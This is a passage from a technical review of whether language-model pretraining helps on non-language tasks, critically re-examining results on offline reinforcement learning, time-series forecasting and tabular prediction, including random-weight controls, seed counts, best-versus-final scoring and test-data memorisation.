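Pretraining on the Markov chain gives a final score 3.7 points higher than pretraining on Wikipedia, with a quarter as many updates. Making the chain more like language lowered the score slightly, to 73.0 when each state depended on the previous two states instead of one, and to 71.8 when it depended on the previous five.

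Even a network trained on independent random tokens ends up with a higher final score than one trained on Wikipedia. Each of the 100 tokens is equally likely at every step, whatever came before, so a network that learns the task perfectly ignores its input and always predicts 1% for each token.

The network doesn't even have to be a transformer. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) is an older method in which a small feedforward network estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Pretraining that network on random states and actions for about four minutes raised its average score from 78.0 to 84.9. Pretraining on independent random data raised it to 83.7, although the ideal prediction for such data is close to the same average vector for every input, so again there is almost nothing to learn.

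The researchers suspect that pretraining makes the later training smoother, and doubt that useful features carry over. This fits the experiments in which random weights with the same means and spreads as GPT-2's recovered much of the benefit of text, and the same comparison would be worth running here. Wikipedia may still teach something useful for control, but the results show that a gain of this size is not evidence that it does. Training the standard Decision Transformer for longer also improves performance more than pretraining on Wikipedia does, so the original baseline was somewhat weak.

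### Seeds, and best against final scores

In the four rows of that table with both scores, the best score is 11 to 14 points higher than the final one, about twice the largest gain from pretraining in the table. The best score is the highest result from regular tests of the agent during training. It favors networks whose performance varies widely, because some of their tests will be lucky. Selecting this score also breaks the rules of the offline setting, where nobody can run the agent to decide when to stop training. The final score in the synthetic-data experiments is the average of the last four tests.

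On the Hopper medium-replay log, the Decision Transformer without pretraining reaches a best score of 77.8 during training but falls to 46.7 by the end. Pretraining on Wikipedia raises the average final score by 2.2 points but the best score by only 0.8, so much of the benefit of pretraining may come from steadier training.

The number of seeds matters because these gains are small. The standard deviations in *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* imply that the difference between two average final scores has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points with 20 seeds. With three seeds, as in the original experiments, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, too large to distinguish a gain of 2.2 points from chance.

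Reid and colleagues also used best scores, so the two sets of results can be compared directly on the nine logs they share. The gain from Wikipedia pretraining falls from 3.6 points in the original to about 1 in the re-test. On the Hopper medium log, which had contributed most to the original gain, it falls from 14.5 to 2.1. The comparison is imperfect because the re-test got much lower scores than the original on one HalfCheetah log, with and without pretraining.

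The speed advantage also nearly disappeared. On average, the Wikipedia model needed 13,200 updates to reach 90% of the standard network's final score, and the standard network needed 14,100. Each update of the Wikipedia model took about 1.7 times as long, because Reid and colleagues' method includes extra training objectives, so the Wikipedia model would have been slower overall. The network pretrained on the Markov chain needed 9,600 updates.

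### Frozen GPT-2 with low-rank adaptation

The best case for text pretraining in control comes from *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Their system, LaMo, keeps GPT-2 frozen and adds LoRA matrices to its attention layers. It also replaces the linear input layers with small multi-layer networks and continues to train on some text, which helps prevent overfitting. They report that 0.7% of the weights are trainable, but that figure matches the LoRA matrices alone. In total, 3.5 million weights are trainable, or 2.7% of the system.

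LaMo does best where data or rewards are scarce. In Kitchen, a simulated robot arm must put several objects in the right positions and earns a reward only when it succeeds. Across Kitchen and a simple reaching task, LaMo averages 47.9 with all the data, compared with 36.5 for the Decision Transformer. With 1% to 50% of the data, the averages are 31.1 and 16.7. On the full medium logs for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, LaMo scores 63.3, about the same as three older methods that use much smaller networks and no pretraining.

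The choice between best and final scores also affects LaMo's results. On the full Kitchen data, LaMo leads the Decision Transformer by 12 points when scores are averaged over the last part of training, but by less than 5 when only the three best checkpoints from each run are used.

Shi and colleagues also ran the control that Reid and colleagues had left out. In an appendix, they replaced GPT-2's weights with frozen random ones and kept the rest of LaMo:

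| Tasks | LaMo with GPT-2 | LaMo with frozen random weights | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen and reaching | 36.7 | 31.6 | 23.3 |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d | 58.8 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

Random weights give about two thirds of LaMo's improvement over the Decision Transformer. Pretraining on text adds another 5 points, with three seeds per setting. This is reasonable evidence that pretraining helps, but three quarters of the gain in the second row comes from Hopper.

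The scores for different amounts of data make this clearer:

| Task and network | 0.5% of the data | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, GPT-2 | 57.0 | 52.0 | 73.7 | 74.1 |
| Hopper, random weights | 43.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 | 64.5 |
| HalfCheetah, GPT-2 | 39.0 | 40.6 | 42.1 | 42.5 |
| HalfCheetah, random weights | 39.2 | 40.6 | 41.4 | 42.8 |
| Walker2d, GPT-2 | 66.9 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 73.3 |
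| Walker2d, random weights | 57.0 | 74.2 | 70.9 | 69.8 |

These figures give a rough estimate of the effective data transferred. On Hopper, the random network needs nearly 10% of the data to match GPT-2's score with 0.5%, so text pretraining has the same effect as almost 20 times more data. On Walker2d the factor is less than two, and on HalfCheetah text pretraining gives no benefit. LaMo has a much larger advantage over the ordinary Decision Transformer, which scores 16.7 on Walker2d with 0.5% of the data, but most of that advantage comes from parts of the system other than text pretraining.

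Shi and colleagues ran two further tests of whether better language models make better controllers. First, they pretrained a network with GPT-2's design on Wikipedia text with the words in random order. It was competitive with the Decision Transformer but fell short of LaMo on some tasks, which they take as evidence that language ability matters. However, a network trained briefly on Wikipedia in its normal order also fell short, so the amount of pretraining may matter more than word order. Second, they tried the much larger LLaMA, adapted in several ways, and found no substantial improvement. They had too little computing power to pursue this further, but if larger text models held more general computation useful for control tasks, LLaMA should have had an advantage.

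## Time-series forecasting with trained input and output layers

A time series is a list of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as hourly electricity use. Its numbers are as unrelated to words as the joint angles in the control tasks. But forecasting is closer than control to what a language model already does, which is to continue a sequence from its earlier items. If training on text gives a model a general skill at this, forecasting is a natural place to look for it. From 2023 on, researchers built several forecasters around frozen language models and reported that they beat specialised ones.

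### From readings to tokens

Most of these forecasters prepare a series in two steps. The first, normalisation, subtracts the mean of an input window, say the last 512 hours, and divides by its standard deviation. The system later reverses both operations on the forecast. Normalisation puts series from a corner shop and a national grid on the same scale, and it reduces the problems caused when a series has drifted upwards since training. It also makes forecasting easier for every model, because a network that outputs only zeros is already predicting the recent average.

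The second step is patching, which cuts the window into short, often overlapping runs of readings. A window of T readings, with patches of length L that start every S readings, gives

P = ⌊(T − L) / S⌋ + 2

patches, where the brackets mean rounding down and one patch comes from padding the end of the series. With 512 readings, patches of 16 and a step of 8, there are 64 patches. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector of the language model's width. Patching shortens the sequence, and each token now holds a small shape, such as a rise or a spike, instead of one reading.

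The output layer typically concatenates the final vectors of all the patches and maps the result linearly to the whole forecast. Because it has separate weights for each patch position, it can weight recent readings differently from old ones even if there is nothing between it and the input layer.

### What GPT4TS, Time-LLM and CALF freeze

| System | Language model | Frozen | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
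| GPT4TS (or OneFitsAll) | First 6 layers of GPT-2 | Attention and feedforward layers | Input and output layers, layer norms, position embeddings |
| Time-LLM | Llama-7B | All of it | Input layer, attention over word embeddings, output layer |
| CALF | First 6 layers of GPT-2 | The original attention and feedforward weights | LoRA matrices, position embeddings, input and output parts |

*One Fits All* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2023) introduced GPT4TS, which has almost the same trained interface as the GPT-2 image experiments. The paper also reports that self-attention behaves much like principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most. Zhou and colleagues offer this as a step towards explaining the "universality" of pretrained transformers. But if attention does this whatever its training data, the finding is better evidence for the architecture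 prior than for anything learned from text.

In *Time-LLM*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023) leave all of the language model's weights unchanged and try to make the series look more like text. They train a small set of "text prototypes", each a mixture of Llama's word embeddings, and use attention to rebuild every patch from them, with queries from the patches and keys and values from the prototypes. They picture the prototypes as phrases such as "short up" or "steady down", but the only training signal is the forecast error, which doesn't tie the prototypes to any phrase. Before the patches, they add a prompt that describes the dataset and the task in words and lists the window's minimum, maximum, median, trend and strongest repeating intervals.

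*CALF* (2024) runs two copies of GPT-2's first six layers. One receives mixtures of word embeddings and the other receives the series, and extra loss terms train them to produce similar features and outputs. Only the copy that receives the series makes the final forecast. Each token stands for the entire recent history of one variable instead of a patch, so the attention layers compare variables, such as temperature and humidity, rather than moments in time. Whatever GPT-2 learned about the order of events in a text is of little use here, because the input layer has already compressed the time axis.

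The interfaces in these systems are much larger than the one around GPT-2 in the image experiments, which had about 0.1 million trained weights. *PowerPM* (2024), which used two of the systems as baselines for electricity data, reports 24 million trained weights out of 105 million in GPT4TS and 59 million out of 7.3 billion in Time-LLM. A network with 24 million trained weights could forecast quite well on its own, so removing the language model is a particularly important control.

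### Taking the language model out

Tan and colleagues re-ran all three systems on 13 datasets, including electricity use, road traffic, influenza and exchange rates. They then tried the three alternatives described earlier: nothing in place of the language model, one attention layer, or one transformer block. With two measures, mean absolute error and mean squared error, each system has 26 comparisons. The first column of numbers is the count that Tan and colleagues report, which gives a win to the alternatives if any one of them beats (or ties with) the original. The second counts only the version with nothing in place of the language model, using their published averages:

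| System | Best of the three alternatives wins | Plain removal wins |
|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 26 of 26 | 16 of 26 |
| CALF | 22 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| GPT4TS | 19 of 26 | 13 of 26 |

The first column makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the original and the three alternatives were equally good and differed only by chance, one of the alternatives would come first in three quarters of the 26 comparisons, or 19.5, which is almost exactly GPT4TS's result. The comparisons also aren't independent, because four of the datasets record the same kind of electrical transformer and appear to contain only two distinct sets of readings, each at two sampling rates.

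A tie is still a bad result for a system that includes a whole language model. Some of the results also fit the architecture explanation fairly well. On traffic, electricity and taxi rides, removing the language model from Time-LLM makes the forecasts worse, but replacing it with a single small transformer block makes them better than the original. Tan and colleagues also built a forecaster from normalisation, patching, one attention layer and a linear output, and found it comparable to the language-model systems on the smaller datasets.

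The re-run of Time-LLM has higher errors than Jin and colleagues published in 15 of the 16 cases where both figures exist. The best alternative would beat the published figures in only 5 of those 16 cases and tie in 2. Comparing versions within one code base is fairer than comparing across papers, so the published figures don't vindicate Time-LLM, but the best alternative's win in all 26 cases probably depends partly on a poor re-run. The re-runs of CALF and GPT4TS mostly match or beat their published figures.

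The extra computing time is much less ambiguous. Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train on a weather dataset, while its versions without Llama took about two minutes. Forecasting with the language model took 28 times as long for Time-LLM, 2.3 times as long for GPT4TS and 1.2 times as long for CALF. Without Llama, Time-LLM has only about 0.2 million weights, so removing Llama seems to have also removed most of the trained word-embedding components, which weren't needed either.

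Tan and colleagues also shuffled the input readings, which should raise a forecaster's error if it makes good use of their order. On hourly data from electrical transformers, shuffling all the readings raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and that of the version without Llama by 56%, so the system was using the order even without Llama. Tan and colleagues conclude that the language-model versions were no more vulnerable to shuffling than the others. The influenza data don't quite fit this conclusion, because Time-LLM's error rose by 99% and those of the alternatives by 73% to 77%. But Time-LLM also had the highest squared error on the influenza data before any shuffling, so its greater sensitivity to order did not produce better forecasts.

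If pretraining substitutes for data, it should help most when data are scarce. With 10% of the training data, the versions of CALF without GPT-2 did better than the full model in 12 of 14 comparisons. Time-LLM did about as well as the version with its language model simply removed, with seven wins, six losses and a tie. On the two hourly electricity-transformer datasets, Time-LLM's squared error was 9% and 11% lower. This is the study's most favourable result for language pretraining, but it uses Time-LLM's published figures, which were generally better than those from the re-run.

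To isolate the effect of pretraining, Tan and colleagues compared four versions of CALF on eight datasets. The version with a randomly initialised GPT-2 trained in full had the lowest error most often, in 8 of 16 comparisons, while the original CALF had the lowest in 3. They take this as evidence that pretraining on text is unnecessary. But when the language model stayed frozen, pretrained weights gave lower error than random ones in 14 of 16 comparisons, though by about 3% at most. CALF was also the least suitable of the three systems for testing whether sequence processing carries over from text, because each of its tokens represents a variable rather than a moment in time.

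### Pretrained, random and absent

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, object that such tests were too small. They argue that a model trained on one dataset at a time has little need for broad prior training, and that earlier systems often kept only a language model's first few layers. They trained a forecaster built around all of GPT-2 on 55 datasets at once and held back 7 more for testing. The 62 datasets together contain over 8 billion readings. They tested the forecaster on the 7 held-back datasets and 10 that were represented in training, and averaged the errors over four forecast lengths.

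In one version GPT-2 stays frozen, and an attention layer first rebuilds the patches from word embeddings, much as in Time-LLM. In the other, GPT-2 trains along with the rest. Qiu and colleagues ran both with pretrained weights, with random weights and with no language model. These are some of the mean squared errors:

| Dataset | Frozen, pretrained | Frozen, random | Removed | Random, then trained in full |
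|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly transformer data | 0.447 | 0.471 | 0.438 | 0.420 |
| Weather | 0.225 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Exchange rates | 0.332 | 0.426 | 0.385 | 0.517 |
| Wind (new) | 1.015 | 1.655 | 1.447 | 1.324 |
| ZafNoo (new) | 0.547 | 0.548 | 0.512 | 0.574 |
| NASDAQ (new) | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 | 0.793 |

With GPT-2 frozen, pretrained weights beat random ones on all 17 datasets by squared error and on 16 by absolute error. This comparison isn't decisive, because the model with GPT-2 removed also beats the one with random weights, on 15 datasets by squared error and all 17 by absolute error. The pretrained model beats the one without GPT-2 on 6 of the 10 familiar datasets and 6 of the 7 new ones.

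A frozen random language model is therefore too easy a control to beat in this system. Its 12 layers mix the patches in a fixed, arbitrary way, and the small trained layers on either side have to compensate so that the forecast can be recovered. A model that distorts the series less will do better, and so will having no language model at all. The first row of the table shows how this can mislead, because pretrained weights cut the error by 5% compared with random ones, yet the forecasts are 2% worse than with no language model. When Qiu and colleagues trained the random weights too, the damage mostly disappeared, and the model beat having no language model on 7 of 10 familiar datasets and all 7 new ones.

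This differs from the image experiments, where a frozen random GPT-2 with trainable layer norms did quite well. The scale of the random weights may matter too. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) also finds that frozen pretrained GPT-2 consistently beats the same network with random weights. It proposes that future work use a better control, with random weights rescaled to have the same singular values (how much a matrix stretches different directions) as the pretrained ones.

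The wins against removal are harder to dismiss, especially on new datasets, but removal is also a flawed comparison here. It leaves a very small network to learn 55 datasets, and it removes the only part that can process the text prompt, which names the dataset and gives background information and statistics. Qiu and colleagues found that omitting the prompt noticeably hurts accuracy, most of all on new datasets. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra information rather than from better processing of the series. The largest win is on NASDAQ, where the removal baseline is suspiciously bad: it gets 1.854, while the stripped form of their other system gets 1.023.

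A fairer test compares the frozen pretrained model with the same network trained in full on the series from random weights (last column). Qiu and colleagues don't emphasise this comparison, but the frozen model has the lower error on 15 of 17 datasets. This is probably the best result for frozen language models in forecasting, and it is the opposite of what happened with images once Rothermel and colleagues tuned the learning rates. However, the two systems feed the series in differently, and Qiu and colleagues used one training procedure for all variants. The original GPT-2 experiments did the same, which made the fully trained network look worse than it was.

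They also trained a router that sends each patch either through GPT-2 or around it. On the new datasets, the router sent 65% to 84% of patches through the pretrained frozen model but only 14% to 26% through the random one, which is consistent with the random model doing harm. But the router's choices are a poor guide to when the pretrained model helps. On ZafNoo, it sent 78% of patches through GPT-2, even though removing GPT-2 gave better forecasts.

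According to Qiu and colleagues, pretrained weights help most on series whose statistical properties shift over time. Qwen3, a stronger language model than GPT-2, did not consistently outperform it. LLaMA had also not consistently outperformed GPT-2 on control tasks.

### A faster start

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* that a language model can help with forecasting because its internal states already move along paths shaped like real time series, so training only has to pick out the useful directions. They used Qwen3-0.6B, a 28-layer model. They sorted normalised readings into 1,024 bins instead of using patches, and assigned each bin to an existing entry in the model's vocabulary.

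Their most unusual experiment uses no numerical input. They ran 1,920 passages from Wikipedia, each 512 tokens long, through the frozen model. For each token t, they joined the states from all 28 layers into one list h_t of 28,672 numbers and reduced it to a single number:

y_t = w · h_t + b

Each passage then becomes a curve of 512 points. No one had paired passages with series, so each training step matched each curve to the nearest real series and adjusted w and b to bring the curve closer to it. A penalty kept the curves from all having similar rhythms. After training, the curves matched 686 different series from a bank of 10,000.

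They repeated this with random weights and with random tokens:

| | Wikipedia text | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | 686 different matches | 4 |
| Random weights | 54 | not reported |

Roger and colleagues conclude that the structure requires both trained weights and meaningful text. The figure of 54 is hard to reconcile with their appendix, which reports an average over the 200 best different matches for the same condition. But the pretrained model's matches are also better, with a mean squared error of 0.44 over the best 200, compared with 0.97 for random weights.

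The resemblance between the matched curves is real but loose. Both curves have a variance of one, so the squared error between them equals 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. On passages outside the training set, the average error was 0.72, which means a correlation of 0.64 with the best match out of 10,000. Part of that resemblance comes from selecting among so many candidates. A text's topic and style change gradually, with occasional jumps, so it wouldn't be surprising if some direction in the model's states followed them. The matches don't show whether the model could use that direction to process actual readings.

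They tested this partly with a retrieval forecast. For each of 500 real series, they took the first 256 readings, found the Wikipedia curve that fitted them best and used the curve's second half as the forecast. The average squared error was 1.91, compared with 2.27 for simply repeating the last reading. But the retrieved curve was more accurate for only 37% of the series, and its lower average error comes from series where repeating the last reading did very badly. If the series had a variance of one here too, the average squared difference between two unrelated curves would be about 2 and a flat forecast at the mean would score about 1, so both methods would have done much worse than forecasting the mean.

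The evidence on training is stronger. Roger and colleagues computed a separate gradient for each of 32 example series and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. When the gradients point in similar directions, a training step that helps with one series also helps with the others. The pretrained model's gradients were similar from the first step. With random weights, the gradients had almost no similarity until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, and the error started to fall only then.

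The speed-ups below show how many times more steps a fully trained network with a random start needed to reach the same error:

| What trains in the pretrained model | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Input embeddings and output layer only | 2.3 |
| LoRA on attention, plus input embeddings and output layer | 3.4 |
| LoRA on attention only | 5.2 |
| Everything | 6.8 |

Only the first row describes a frozen language model in the strict sense, and it has the smallest speed-up. Following Hernandez and colleagues, Roger and colleagues call these figures effective data transfer. Their appendix defines that measure as a difference in the amount of data, but the figures are ratios of training steps. Oddly, training the input and output layers as well as the LoRA matrices gives a smaller speed-up than training the matrices alone. One random seed per setting is too few to tell whether this difference is noise.

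The pretrained and random networks had reached similar errors by step 4,096, so text pretraining sped up training but did not improve the final forecasts. The early advantage was also not enough to compete with other forecasters. At step 128, the best pretrained version had a one-step error of 20.1, measured with a score for probabilistic forecasts, compared with 154.5 for its random counterpart. Chronos-2, a model trained on time series, scored 10.9, and ARIMA, a statistical method from the 1970s, scored 11.9. The same Qwen3 model, given the numbers as text with no further training, scored 213.5.

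Pretraining may help only because it leaves the weights at a convenient scale, as in some of the original GPT-2 experiments. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate this explanation from the geometric one. After training, the pretrained and randomly initialized networks also responded very similarly to simple waves, scoring 0.86 to 0.99 on a measure where 1 means the same arrangement of points. A random start therefore leads to much the same representation, but later in training.

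### Models trained on time series

Forecasters built on language models also have to compete with time-series foundation models. These networks are pretrained on large collections of time series and can forecast a new series without further training. *MOMENT* (2024) introduced an early family of them and found that they beat GPT4TS and Time-LLM on many tasks. It also reports that pretraining on time series reached a lower loss when it started from random weights than from a language model's weights. This roughly fits Hernandez and colleagues' finding that pretraining helps less, and can even hurt, once the new data are plentiful.

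*t0* (2026) compares released models on GIFT-Eval, the most widely used public leaderboard, which Google's TimesFM 3.0 led in September 2026. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) sorts the benchmark's series into eight groups, and for short forecasts TimesFM 3.0's error is 30% to 49% lower than the error from repeating the last seasonal cycle. Qiu and colleagues' frozen GPT-2 beat the 2024 versions of three time-series models, Chronos, UniTS and Moirai, on 5 of the 7 new datasets. That is weak evidence of how it would do against current models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* finds no established evidence that language models extrapolate numbers more accurately than specialised forecasters.

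Pretrained time-series models do not perform best on every dataset either. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, compared several of these models, again not the newest, with four standard methods on 30 datasets. The pretrained models won on 16 datasets no matter how much training data the standard methods had. The standard methods pulled ahead on 6 datasets with 5% of the training data or less, and on the remaining 8 they needed at least 20% to do so.

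Small differences in rank on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard are weak evidence that one entry forecasts better than another. The leaderboard ranks 128 entries on 97 test configurations, but these come from only 28 datasets, and results on configurations from the same dataset tend to be correlated. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) calculates that the benchmark can reliably separate entries only if they are at least about 6.8 places apart.

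Overlap between training and test data is a harder problem. The standard test sets are public and older than the models, so they often end up in the training collections. To test a new model strictly, *Scale-Aware Pretraining of Time Series Foundation Models via Multi-Patch Token Alignment* (2026) had to remove everything that overlapped with GIFT-Eval from a common training collection and train again. A language model that was trained on no time series may therefore lose to one that was trained on the test data or something very close to it.

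Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tried to avoid this by testing only on readings from 2026, which they say is after the release of every model they used. Among 13 forecasting methods, pretrained time-series models won on 5 of 7 groups of series. Theta, a simple statistical method, ranked first on Danish electricity data, though not clearly ahead of the leading pretrained models. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from repeating an earlier value.

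Even this did not remove the problem. The largest gains, of up to 28% over the best classical method, were on Wikipedia page views, which make up most of TimesFM's training data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore compared the TimesFM and Chronos models on the same series. TimesFM ranked 0.53 places better on Wikipedia series and only 0.09 places better on the others. The difference is modest, and Chronos-2 also beat the best classical method on daily page views by 21%, so training on Wikipedia data may not explain the whole gain. But a model can evidently benefit from training on years of similar series, even if the test period was not in its training data. A fair comparison between language models and time-series models would need kinds of data that neither was trained on, and few developers describe their training data in enough detail to identify them.

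## Tabular data

Unlike a time series, a table usually has named columns, such as "age" or "education". A language model may have learned in training that people with doctorates tend to earn more than people who left school early, and it can predict incomes from that without doing any computation on the other rows. Many well-known tables are also on the web with the answers included, so a model may have memorized the answers. The best evidence for general computation comes from tables where neither the column names nor memorization helps.

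### Writing out a row

The usual method turns each row into short sentences. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) gives a census example in which one row becomes "The age is 42. The education is Master. The gain is 594." The prompt ends with a question about whether this person earns more than 50,000 dollars, and the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" give the prediction.

A row can also be written without descriptive column names. One template in *LIFT* (Dinh, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) calls the columns x1, x2 and so on, and the answer y. With education coded as a number, the same person might become "x1=42, x2=14, x3=594".

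Most of the best-known results come from models trained on tables. Dinh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, and GPT-J with LoRA, on each new table. Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned T0, an 11-billion-parameter language model, on a few labelled rows, so their system is frozen only when it has no labelled rows. In *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) built TabuLa-8B by training all the weights of Llama 3 8B on 4 million web tables. They then froze the model and put up to 32 rows of each new table in its prompt.

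### Models fine-tuned on tables

The standard baseline is XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. On 14 real tables, fine-tuned GPT-3 beat XGBoost on four, tied on one and lost on nine. Its largest win, by 99.7% to 59.3%, was on a table whose 100 columns are successive points on a curve. The order of those columns is therefore informative, as word order is in text.

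Dinh and colleagues also put up to 50 rows in the prompt of GPT-3 without training it. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Table | Rows in prompt | Always the commonest class | Frozen GPT-3 | Fine-tuned on the same rows | Fine-tuned on all rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35 | 70.7 | 62.1 | 70.7 | 71.3 |
| Teaching assistants | 50 | 35.5 | 37.6 | 33.3 | 65.6 |
| Vehicles | 14 | 25.9 | 28.8 | 23.7 | 70.2 |
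| Hamsters | 43 | 53.3 | 57.8 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Customers | 29 | 68.2 | 60.6 | 63.3 | 84.9 |
| LED digits | 33 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 11.3 | 69.3 |

Frozen GPT-3 is never more than five points better than always giving the most common answer, and on three tables it is worse. Fine-tuning on the same examples does little better, so the main problem may be that there are too few examples rather than that the model is frozen. (The paper misprints the 11.0 in the last row as 68.67 but gives it correctly elsewhere.)

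The random-weights control is hard to interpret. On four well-separated clusters of points, GPT-J scored 96.2% when it started from pretrained weights and 25.7% when it started from random ones, where guessing gives 25%. But a random network can fail simply because it can't write an answer, as with the questions about pictures. The random network was also trained in full, while the pretrained one was trained with LoRA.

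Hegselmann and colleagues tested few-shot learning more thoroughly, on nine tables. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaging their published scores gives this picture:

| Labelled rows | TabLLM | XGBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | not possible | not possible |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
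| 8 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 512 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

With only four training rows, XGBoost is a weak baseline. It scores exactly 0.50 on all nine datasets, with no variation between seeds, which suggests that it gave every test row the same prediction. TabPFN, a transformer trained on synthetic tables, is a fairer comparison, and it is ahead of the language model by the time there are 16 training rows.

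On the census income data, TabLLM's early lead comes from T0's pretraining. TabLLM scored 0.84 with no labelled rows and still 0.84 with 64, so it learned almost nothing from the examples. XGBoost and TabPFN needed 128 rows to reach that score, which puts the effective data transferred from T0's pretraining at roughly 128 rows. TabLLM's predictions without examples relied heavily on capital gains and advanced degrees.

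### TabuLa-8B and its re-test

The most impressive headline result came from TabuLa-8B. Gardner and colleagues tested it on 329 tables, with 1 to 32 rows in the prompt. It was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than XGBoost and TabPFN trained on the same rows, and 10 to 20 points more accurate than the original Llama 3.

In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) re-tested TabuLa-8B on 165 of those tables and compared it with always giving the most common answer, a comparison the original paper had not made. TabuLa-8B's median advantage over that baseline was 2.5 points on questions with two possible answers and −0.3 points on those with several categories. Nearly all of its advantage came from tasks that involved predicting which quarter of the range a number fell in, where the median advantage was 32.6 points.

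Many of those tasks involved stock prices. The model had to classify a closing price given the day's opening, high, low and adjusted closing prices, but the adjusted closing price is often the same as the closing price. Gorla and Puduppully also found test rows, with their answers, in the training data. For a table about women's employment, the training data contained all 753 rows under slightly different column names. Gardner and colleagues had checked for overlap by matching columns and found no sign that it inflated the results, but such a check could miss tables with renamed columns.

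The re-test overstates one of its findings. Gorla and Puduppully fine-tuned Llama 3 on general instructions without any tables, and report that this "recovers 92.2%" of TabuLa-8B's accuracy on ordinary classification (58.6% against 63.5%). But always giving the most common answer scores 57.0%, which is already 90% of TabuLa-8B's accuracy. The instruction-tuned model beats that baseline by 1.6 points, compared with 6.5 for TabuLa-8B.

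The result most relevant to latent ability is that the original Llama 3, given four examples, scored 9.4 points lower than always giving the most common answer would. Instruction training raised its score by 11 points, but mostly by eliciting the ability to answer in the right format.

### Regression from examples in the prompt

Larger frozen models do better on clean numerical problems. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave 12 language models 50 examples of inputs and outputs, labelled only "Feature 0" and so on, and asked for the next output. In one test, the output depended linearly on one of three inputs. These are the average absolute errors over 100 random datasets:

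| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Claude 3 Opus can't have memorized these numbers, because they were freshly generated, and it had no column names as clues. Its performance is therefore good evidence that a frozen language model can find a simple numerical rule from examples. It is weaker evidence that the model rivals standard methods, because Vacareanu and colleagues left all of those at their default settings. Tree methods also approximate a straight line with steps, and they need more than 50 examples to do that well.

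The models also did well on several curved functions, including new ones that Vacareanu and colleagues invented so that the models would not have seen them in training. The models did poorly when a random neural network had produced the outputs. Gradient boosting had a lower error than Claude 3 Opus on each of five real tables, and on the one about liver disorders, Claude did worse than predicting the average.

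It is unclear how the models arrive at their answers. When Claude 3 Opus explained one prediction, it wrote out a regression formula and gave the result as 436.60, close to the true value of 434.54. But the formula comes to 4,070.70, so the model did not get its estimate from the calculation it described.

### Remembered tables and hidden names

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised public tables. In one test, they showed the model several consecutive rows from a random place in the file and asked for the next row word for word. Nobody can work out the exact measurements of the next flower or patient from the rows before it, so a model that gets them right must have seen them. GPT-4 could reproduce essentially all of four popular tables: Titanic passengers, diabetes patients, wines and irises. They found no sign of memorisation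 on tables that had not been freely available before 2022.

They then measured accuracy with 20 examples in the prompt and changed the data in steps. First they altered digits that don't affect the answer, then reworded the column names, and finally replaced the names with X1, X2 and so on and rescaled every number. Averaging their results for GPT-4 gives these accuracies in per cent:

| Format | Five popular tables | Four new tables |
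|---|---|---|
| Original | 89 | 69 |
| Digits altered | 85 | 70 |
| Columns reworded | 83 | 70 |
| Names and scales hidden | 74 | 55 |

The second column leaves out a fifth new table, about a fictional spaceship. On the popular tables, small changes that shouldn't matter lowered accuracy by 6 points. On Titanic, altering a few digits and garbling the names lowered it from 96% to 82%. Accuracy showed no such drop on the new tables, so memorization is the likely cause. In the original format, GPT-4 beat logistic regression on three of the five popular tables and on none of the new ones. But logistic regression probably trained on far more than 20 rows, since it reached 86% on a census table.

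Hiding the column names and scales lowers GPT-4's accuracy on the new tables by about 15 points, to not far above guessing. The statistical problem is almost unchanged, so most of GPT-4's earlier advantage over guessing came from using the meaning of the columns.

Experiments on the fine-tuned models give the same result, but only when there are few examples. Removing or shuffling the column names hurt TabLLM with no examples or very few, and shuffling made no difference beyond 16. When Gardner and colleagues renamed the columns X1, X2 and so on, TabuLa-8B lost 3 to 5 points at 16 examples and nothing at 32. So a model trained on tables can use the values themselves when it has enough rows. But the models may partly be recalling values from training, which renaming the columns doesn't change.

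*Variable names provide priors* (2026) compares prompted language models with seven standard methods on the same examples. It finds that the language models perform best when the variable names match the values they describe. *PHBench* (2026) reports that boosted trees substantially outperform language models at predicting start-up funding from anonymised numbers. That test is less informative because the language models were given no examples, so they had almost no information on which to base a prediction.

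### Why more columns hurt

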